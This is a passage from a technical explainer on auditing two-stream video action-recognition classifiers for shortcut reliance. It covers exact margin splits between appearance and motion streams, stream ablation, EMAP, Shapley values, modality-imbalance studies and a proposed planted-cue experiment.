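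Even so, the design can't guarantee that a motion concept depends only on motion. All three kinds of concept score come from the same list of numbers, which also contains information about the place. If a certain pose sequence nearly always occurs on golf courses in the training videos, the concept layer could learn to detect it from the grass. The explanation would then attribute the prediction to a swing when it actually came from the scene. Pose sequences also include posture, which is static.

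### What an explanation can establish by itself

In DANCE, the contributions show exactly how the final layer computed its scores, but not what in the video produced each concept. A gradient-based saliency map shows how the score would respond to very small changes in the pixels, but gives little indication of how it would change if the sink disappeared.

The factored masks reveal more because the classifier is run on the edited clip. If it still predicts "wash" from a frozen picture, that picture is enough for the prediction. The classifier may still use movement in an ordinary clip, though. Suppose it predicts "wash" whenever it detects either a running tap or scrubbing hands. The mask search starts with every frame below the 0.5 threshold, so once a picture of the tap is enough, the search is unlikely to add the frames that show the scrubbing. The classifier would then appear to rely entirely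 on the tap, even though it would also predict "wash" for someone scrubbing a pan with no tap in view.

Further edits are needed to tell these possibilities apart. A researcher could make one version of the clip that keeps the scrubbing but removes the tap, and another that keeps the tap but stops the scrubbing. A classifier that accepts either cue would predict "wash" for both versions, while one that relies only on the tap would not predict it for the first. Repeating this across many clips would show whether the shortcut affects the whole class or just the clip being explained.

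## Whether separate streams make reliance easier to audit

With separate appearance and motion inputs, a researcher can remove or replace one without changing the other. A single-stream network receives both through the same pixels, so changing one usually disturbs the other. In some two-stream designs, researchers can also calculate exactly how much each stream contributed to a prediction.

### Splitting a prediction exactly

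Before a network produces probabilities, it gives each class a raw score, called a logit. The **margin** of one class over another is the first class's logit minus the second's, so it is positive when the first class has the higher logit.

Suppose a two-stream model averages the raw scores of its streams. For the person walking across the golf course, the appearance stream gives "golf swing" a margin of +4 over "walking", and the motion stream gives it a margin of −1. The model's margin is

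(4 − 1) / 2 = 2 − 0.5 = +1.5

so it predicts "golf swing". Appearance contributed +2 and motion −0.5. Without the appearance part the model would have predicted "walking", so appearance decided the outcome.

The same split works when a model joins the final features of its streams and classifies them with one linear layer. As Xu, Cui and colleagues (2025), in *BalanceBenchmark*, point out, the weights of that layer fall into one block per stream:

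scores = W_A · h_A + W_M · h_M + b

Here h_A and h_M are the final features of the appearance and motion streams, W_A and W_M are their blocks of weights, and b holds one constant per class. The margin between two classes is therefore the sum of an appearance part, a motion part and a constant that is the same for every clip. In CG2-X3D, which has this design, Kumar and Giese rescale each stream's features to length 1, join them and apply one linear layer, so every margin splits exactly into these three parts.

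A stream's contribution can also include a constant that is the same for every clip. If the appearance stream favours "golf swing" by 3 points on the average clip, then only 1 of its 4 points for the walker clip comes from what that clip shows. Subtracting each stream's average contribution over the test set corrects for this.

The calculation needs no edited videos or further training. A researcher can run it on every test clip and rank the clips by how strongly appearance outweighed motion, which would put the walker near the top.

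### Where the split breaks down

Many two-stream models average probabilities instead of raw scores. With only two classes, an appearance margin of +4 and a motion margin of −1 correspond to probabilities of 0.982 and 0.269 for "golf swing". Their average is 0.625, which corresponds to a combined margin of 0.51. If the appearance margin doubled to +8, the combined margin would rise by only 0.04. But if the motion margin were +8 instead of −1, the same change in appearance would raise the combined margin by 3.3. The effect of appearance on the combined margin therefore depends on the motion stream.

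The gap between the averaged probabilities still splits into two parts, one from each stream, but each part depends on all the other classes. If the motion stream assigns almost all its probability to "walking the dog", its probabilities for "golf swing" and "walking" both fall almost to zero. Its part of the gap between them also falls almost to zero, even if its margin between the two is still −1.

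Extra layers after the streams join cause a different problem. Wang, Tran and Feiszli (2019), in *What Makes Training Multi-modal Classification Networks Hard?*, passed the joined features through two more layers before the prediction layer. A unit in such a layer could compute max(0, a + m − 1), where a is 1 if a golf club is visible and m is 1 if the arms swing, and each is 0 otherwise. The unit outputs 1 only when both are present, so there is no correct way to divide that 1 between the streams.

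SlowFast ends in a single layer, and its margins divide exactly into a contribution from the final Slow features and a contribution from the final Fast features. But its cross connections have already passed Fast features to the Slow stream, so a large contribution from the Slow features may come from movement that the Fast stream detected.

### The case against auditing by stream

Even an exact split of the score between the streams doesn't separate relevant cues from spurious ones. The appearance stream's +4 for the walker could come from the grass or from the person's posture. The motion stream's contribution is just as mixed, because optical flow contains outlines and camera movement as well as the actor's movement.

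Both streams can also follow the same shortcut. Suppose the appearance stream recognises a horse by its coat and the motion stream recognises it by its moving outline, and each gives "horse riding" a margin of +3. They would give the same margin to a clip of a person leading a horse on foot. Because the streams agree and contribute equally, a researcher who looks for clips where one stream outweighs the other would miss the mistake.

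An audit doesn't require separate streams. Vasu and colleagues' masks work on trained classifiers with a single input, and DANCE gives separate motion, object and scene concepts from one network. Swapping backgrounds works on any model.

### When one stream learns very little

A two-stream model may hardly use one of its streams, especially if both train together. Wang and colleagues found that on Kinetics, an RGB network alone reached 72.6 percent accuracy and a flow network alone reached 62.1 percent. A network trained jointly on both inputs reached only 71.3 percent, even though it could have matched the RGB network by giving flow no weight.

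Wang and colleagues attribute the loss to overfitting. The joint network has more parameters, and its streams overfit at different rates, so no single training schedule suits both. Their remedy, Gradient-Blending, gives each stream its own classifier and loss in addition to the joint one. It weights each loss in proportion to

G / O²

where G is the recent improvement on held-out data and O is the recent growth in the gap between training and held-out loss. With RGB and sound as inputs, this raised accuracy on Kinetics from 71.7 to 75.8 percent. The extra classifiers would also help an auditor, because they show what each stream predicts without the other.

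Training the streams separately avoids competition between them. Carreira and Zisserman trained I3D this way, and averaging the two streams' predictions gave higher accuracy on Kinetics-400 than either stream alone.

In 2022, Wu, Jastrzębski and colleagues, in *Characterizing and Overcoming the Greedy Nature of Learning*, proposed that joint training is greedy. A network comes to rely on the input it learns from fastest, then stops learning from the other. They tested this on networks with two branches joined by cross connections. To cut a branch off from the other input, they replaced the information arriving at each connection with its average over the training set. The **conditional utilisation rate** of motion, given appearance, would be

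u(motion | appearance) = (accuracy with motion − accuracy without motion) / accuracy with motion

with both accuracies measured at the output of the appearance branch. If that branch is right on 80 percent of clips normally and on 60 percent when cut off, the rate is 0.25.

One of their networks recognised hand gestures from RGB video and depth, the distance of each point from the camera. The rate for depth given RGB was 0.63, meaning that the RGB branch lost nearly two thirds of its accuracy without depth. The rate for RGB given depth was only 0.01, so the depth branch lost almost nothing without RGB. Wu and colleagues conclude that the network made almost no use of RGB.

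Xu and colleagues explain how one stream can slow the other's learning. Training changes the weights in proportion to the error. When two classes have equal scores, the right one has a probability of 0.5, so the error is 0.5. If the appearance stream alone produces a margin of +4 for the right class, the error drops to 0.018. For that clip, the motion stream receives corrections about 28 times smaller, even if it has learned nothing. An easy shortcut in the appearance stream could therefore be why the motion stream never learned the action.

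### More recent evidence on uneven learning

*BalanceBenchmark* compares 17 methods for correcting this imbalance on seven datasets. On UCF101, flow alone reached 70.55 percent accuracy, RGB alone 78.60 percent and ordinary joint training 81.80 percent. The best method, which hides some features of the dominant stream during training, reached 86.91 percent. Joint training therefore beat either stream alone, unlike on Kinetics, but the same two streams could have supported accuracy at least five points higher.

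Xu and colleagues also found that the video and audio streams each did worse inside a joint model than when trained alone. They report this comparison only for CREMA-D, a dataset of video and sound of actors expressing emotions, so it is indirect evidence about RGB and flow.

Making the streams contribute equally is not a sensible goal in itself. On CREMA-D, reducing the imbalance improved accuracy at first, but reducing it further lowered accuracy, sometimes below that of ordinary joint training. Xu and colleagues attribute this to some inputs containing more information than others.

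A neglected stream may also deteriorate during training. Xiong, Li and colleagues (2026), in *GeoBalance*, looked for two signs in the weaker stream's features. Clips of the same class vary in fewer ways, and different classes become harder to tell apart. They measure the first with

D = (sum of the variances)² / (sum of the squared variances)

where the variances belong to independent directions in which the features can vary. If ten directions vary equally, D is 10. If only one varies, D is 1. A model can show both signs and still have good overall accuracy, because the stronger stream makes up for the weaker one.

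Their method rebuilds the weaker stream when both signs appear. On UCF101 with fixed pretrained networks, it reached 83.12 percent accuracy, compared with 80.92 percent for joint training and 85.12 percent for the older Gradient-Blending method. Xiong and colleagues suggest that the RGB and flow features may already have been usable, and that the main problem was how the model weighted them. Their method helped much more on CREMA-D and Kinetics-Sounds, another dataset of video and sound, so the case for a collapsing stream is weaker on UCF101 than on those two.

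Which stream dominates also depends on the design. *Plug, Play, and Fortify* (2026) identifies video, not flow, as the dominant input on UCF101, and RGB also led by eight points in *BalanceBenchmark*. But flow led by almost eleven points in the original 2014 model, whose motion stream took ten flow fields at once. Xiong and colleagues follow *BalanceBenchmark*'s data processing, and their motion stream takes one field at a time, which leaves out most of the movement.

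Pretraining can widen the gap between the streams further. In *A Heterogeneous Two-Stream Framework for Video Action Recognition with Comparative Fusion Analysis*, RGB alone reached 95.94 percent on UCF11, a dataset with 11 actions, while flow alone reached 49.69 percent. The RGB network was pretrained on a large collection of photographs, but the flow network started from scratch and soon overfitted. When only the RGB network is pretrained, a weak motion stream is poor evidence that movement is uninformative.

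### Three ways to take a stream away

Stream ablation can mean three different experiments, which answer different questions:

| Method | What it tests | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Blank out one stream at test time | How much the trained model depends on it | The blank input may be unlike anything in training |
| Use another clip's input for that stream | The same, with realistic input | The other clip supports its own label |
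| Retrain the model without the stream | What the remaining stream can learn alone | The result is a different model |

Setting the flow input to zero gives the model the flow of a motionless clip, so it may favour actions with little movement. Wu and colleagues instead replaced the motion stream's features with their training average, which reduces this problem. In a model with one linear layer after the streams, this replacement removes exactly the clip-to-clip variation that the motion stream contributes to the margin.

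A replacement from another clip is realistic but can mislead the model. If the walker's flow is replaced with flow from a tennis clip, the motion stream may favour "playing tennis". Accuracy then falls because of the false evidence as well as the lost evidence. Frames and flow from different clips also don't line up, so a network that combines them early may receive flow showing the outline of an arm where the frame shows sky. Wu and colleagues credit Gat and colleagues (2021) with a version of this method that shuffles one input's features between examples.

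Retraining a model without one stream avoids unnatural inputs, but it can greatly understate how much the original model used that stream. On UCF101 in *BalanceBenchmark*, RGB alone scored only 3.2 points below the joint model. The joint model could still lose far more if flow were removed at test time, because its RGB stream may be weaker than one trained alone. A small loss after retraining and a large loss at test time would mean that RGB contains most of the needed information but the joint model gets it from flow.

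### Averaging over mismatched clips

Replacing an input with just one other clip's makes the result depend on which clip the researcher picks. Hessel and Lee (2020), in *Does my multimodal model learn cross-modal interactions?*, average over all possible replacements instead. Their method is called **EMAP**, for empirical multimodally-additive projection. For a two-stream video model, it would work as follows:

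1. Run the model on the frames of every test clip i paired with the flow of every test clip j, and record the raw scores f(i, j).
2. Average the scores for the frames of clip i over all flows, and the scores for the flow of clip i over all frames.
3. Add these two averages and subtract the average over all pairs.
4. Compare the accuracy of the new scores with that of the original model.

With N clips, the new score for clip i is

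EMAP(i) = (1/N) Σ_j f(i, j) + (1/N) Σ_j f(j, i) − (1/N²) Σ_j Σ_k f(j, k)

One equation in the paper prints a plus before the last term, but the algorithm subtracts it.

Suppose one clip shows a golfer swinging, another shows a person walking through a living room, and the margin for "golf swing" is +3 when the golfer's frames are paired with the golfer's flow and −1 for the other three pairings. The margin for the golfer's frames, averaged over both clips' flow, is (3 − 1)/2 = +1. The margin for the golfer's flow, averaged over both clips' frames, is also +1, and the average over all four pairings is 0. EMAP therefore gives the golfer's clip a margin of 1 + 1 − 0 = +2. The remaining point depends on the combination of frames and flow.

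Hessel and Lee prove that, among all models that add separate scores for the two inputs, EMAP has the smallest squared error relative to the original model's scores over all input pairs. If the original model already adds its streams' raw scores, EMAP leaves its predictions unchanged. For other models, EMAP gives an approximate split, and the drop in accuracy measures how much the approximation matters.

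Hessel and Lee tested EMAP only on images and text. On artificial data where the answer depended entirely on the combination of two inputs, EMAP reduced a neural network's accuracy from 99.0 to 53.8 percent, close to the 50 percent expected from guessing. On VQA 2.0, a set of questions about pictures that its creators balanced so that models need both the picture and the question, one transformer's accuracy fell from 70.3 to 40.5 percent. But on seven tasks without such balancing, EMAP usually reduced performance little or not at all, even for models that can combine inputs in complex ways. Hessel and Lee conclude that the better performance of those models often can't be credited to combining the inputs.

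The method requires many runs, since 500 clips give 250,000 pairs. In a model without cross connections, each stream needs to process each clip only once, and only the layers after the streams meet must run for every pair. In SlowFast, the cross connections run only from the Fast stream to the Slow one, so the Fast stream also processes each clip once, but most of the Slow stream must run again for every pair. A single-stream network that takes only RGB frames has no separate flow input to pair with them, so this audit does require separate inputs.

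### Shapley values, and why the test set matters

Another approach gives each stream a share of the model's accuracy. Let v(A) be the accuracy with appearance alone, v(M) with motion alone, v(A, M) with both and v(∅) with neither. The **Shapley value** of a stream is the accuracy it adds, averaged over the two orders in which the streams can join the model:

φ_A = ½ [v(A) − v(∅)] + ½ [v(A, M) − v(M)]

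φ_M = ½ [v(M) − v(∅)] + ½ [v(A, M) − v(A)]

The two values always add up to the full model's accuracy minus the accuracy with neither stream. Xu and colleagues calculate them by masking inputs of a trained model, and measure imbalance as the difference between them.

Kumar and Giese did not calculate Shapley values for CG2-X3D, but the average accuracies they published are enough to do so. The last two columns below are new arithmetic from those accuracies, with chance accuracy of 0.20 as v(∅):

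| Test videos | RGB alone | Flow alone | Both | Shapley value, RGB | Shapley value, flow |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UCF5, ordinary clips | 0.955 | 0.769 | 0.948 | 0.47 | 0.28 |
| AFD5, moving noise | 0.249 | 0.676 | 0.684 | 0.03 | 0.46 |
| AFF5, flickering dots | 0.197 | 0.609 | 0.643 | 0.01 | 0.43 |

For RGB on UCF5, for example, the sum is ½ (0.955 − 0.20) + ½ (0.948 − 0.769), or about 0.47.

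RGB appears to be the more important stream on ordinary clips, but it contributes almost nothing on the noise versions of clips from the same five classes. The networks had the same training in each row, so the difference comes entirely from the test videos. A statement that a model "relies mostly on appearance" is therefore incomplete without the test set. Testing on ordinary UCF5 clips or on noise can't show how the model would treat a push-up in an unusual place.

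The 0.28 credited to flow on UCF5 can also mislead. Almost all of it comes from the ordering in which flow is added first, so it mostly reflects what flow can do alone. Adding flow to RGB slightly lowered accuracy on these clips.

These figures probably describe what each stream can learn separately rather than what one trained model depends on. Kumar and Giese fine-tuned all their models for ten epochs with five random seeds, which suggests that they trained the single-stream versions separately, but they don't say so outright. Masking the streams of one trained CG2-X3D could give different values. The small values are also uncertain, because the accuracy of flow alone on AFD5 had a standard deviation of 0.072 between runs. A change of that size would move RGB's value of 0.03 by about 0.036, enough to make it negative.

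Two streams can have equal Shapley values even when both rely on the same shortcut. Suppose a five-class model recognises riding by the horse, and classifies 90 percent of test clips correctly with frames alone, with flow alone and with both. Measured against a chance accuracy of 20 percent, each stream has a value of 0.35, although neither has learned to distinguish riding from the presence of a horse.

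### How a stream result can narrow the search

Stream results are more useful for choosing the next test than for deciding what the classifier relies on. If the appearance stream decided the label of the walker's clip, the researcher can start by replacing the golf course, then change the clothes and any objects. If the motion stream had favoured "golf swing", colour couldn't have been the direct cause, and it would be better to start by stabilising the clip or exchanging its camera path.

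Clips on which the streams disagree are especially useful. In the walker's case, the motion stream favoured the right label but the appearance stream outweighed it, much as happens in a composite video that puts an actor in the wrong scene. Researchers can find such clips in ordinary footage without making composites. Someone still has to watch them, because in some clips the appearance stream will be right and a camera pan will have caused the motion stream's error. Looking for disagreement will also miss clips where the streams share a shortcut, such as the horse clip.

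Separate inputs also let a researcher edit appearance without changing motion, for example by putting the golfer on a bowling lane in the RGB frames and keeping the original flow. In a single-stream network, the same edit also changes the apparent movement along the edges of the pasted figure. If a two-stream model has no cross connections and adds its streams' raw scores, the motion stream's contribution to the margin stays the same, so any change in the prediction comes from the edited frames.

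Experiments are needed to measure how much time this saves. Kowal and colleagues came close to a matched test when they compared SlowFast with separately trained Slow and Fast networks, but they measured what the units encode, not whether an auditor would find a shortcut sooner in one design than in the other.

### A test with planted cues

To compare the designs fairly, researchers need models whose shortcuts they already know, which they can get by planting a cue in the training data. Image researchers do something similar. The dataset CGMNIST, one of those used in *Balanced Multimodal Learning* (2025), has a grey and a colour input, and the colour input comes from adding colour biases to the grey one. A video version could work as follows:

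1. Choose ten actions that people can recognise from movement, and make four versions of the training clips. In the first, a faint tint over the whole picture matches the action in 90 percent of clips. In the second, a slow added pan does. In the third, a small ball crosses the picture, and both its colour and its path match the action. The fourth contains the same tints, pans and balls at random.
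2. Train two networks on each version, several times. One has separate streams for frames and flow, joined by a single linear layer. The other receives the same frames and flow stacked together as one input. Both should have about the same number of parameters and the same pretraining.
3. Give test clips the cue of a different action and count how often each network's prediction follows it. This establishes which networks really learned the shortcut.
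4. Hand the networks to auditors who don't know which version each one trained on. Allow the same number of edited-video tests for both designs, and let the auditors also split margins and exchange inputs in the two-stream networks.
5. Compare how often the auditors identify the planted cue, how many tests they need, and how often they report a shortcut in the fourth version.

Each cue has to reach only the intended stream. A tint is suitable for the first version because changes in colour hardly affect a motion stream, as Sevilla-Lara and colleagues found. A coloured patch in the corner would be a worse choice because, whenever the camera moved, the patch would stay still against the moving background and appear in the flow. For the pan, the appearance stream should take only one frame at a time, since a stream that takes several could also detect the pan.

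The comparison should also match networks by how often they follow the cue. If the two-stream networks learned the tint less strongly, auditors might miss it for that reason alone. Separate streams should help most with the tint and the pan, which each reach only one stream, and least with the ball, which reaches both. If auditors found the tint just as quickly in the single-stream networks, the exact split would have little practical value.
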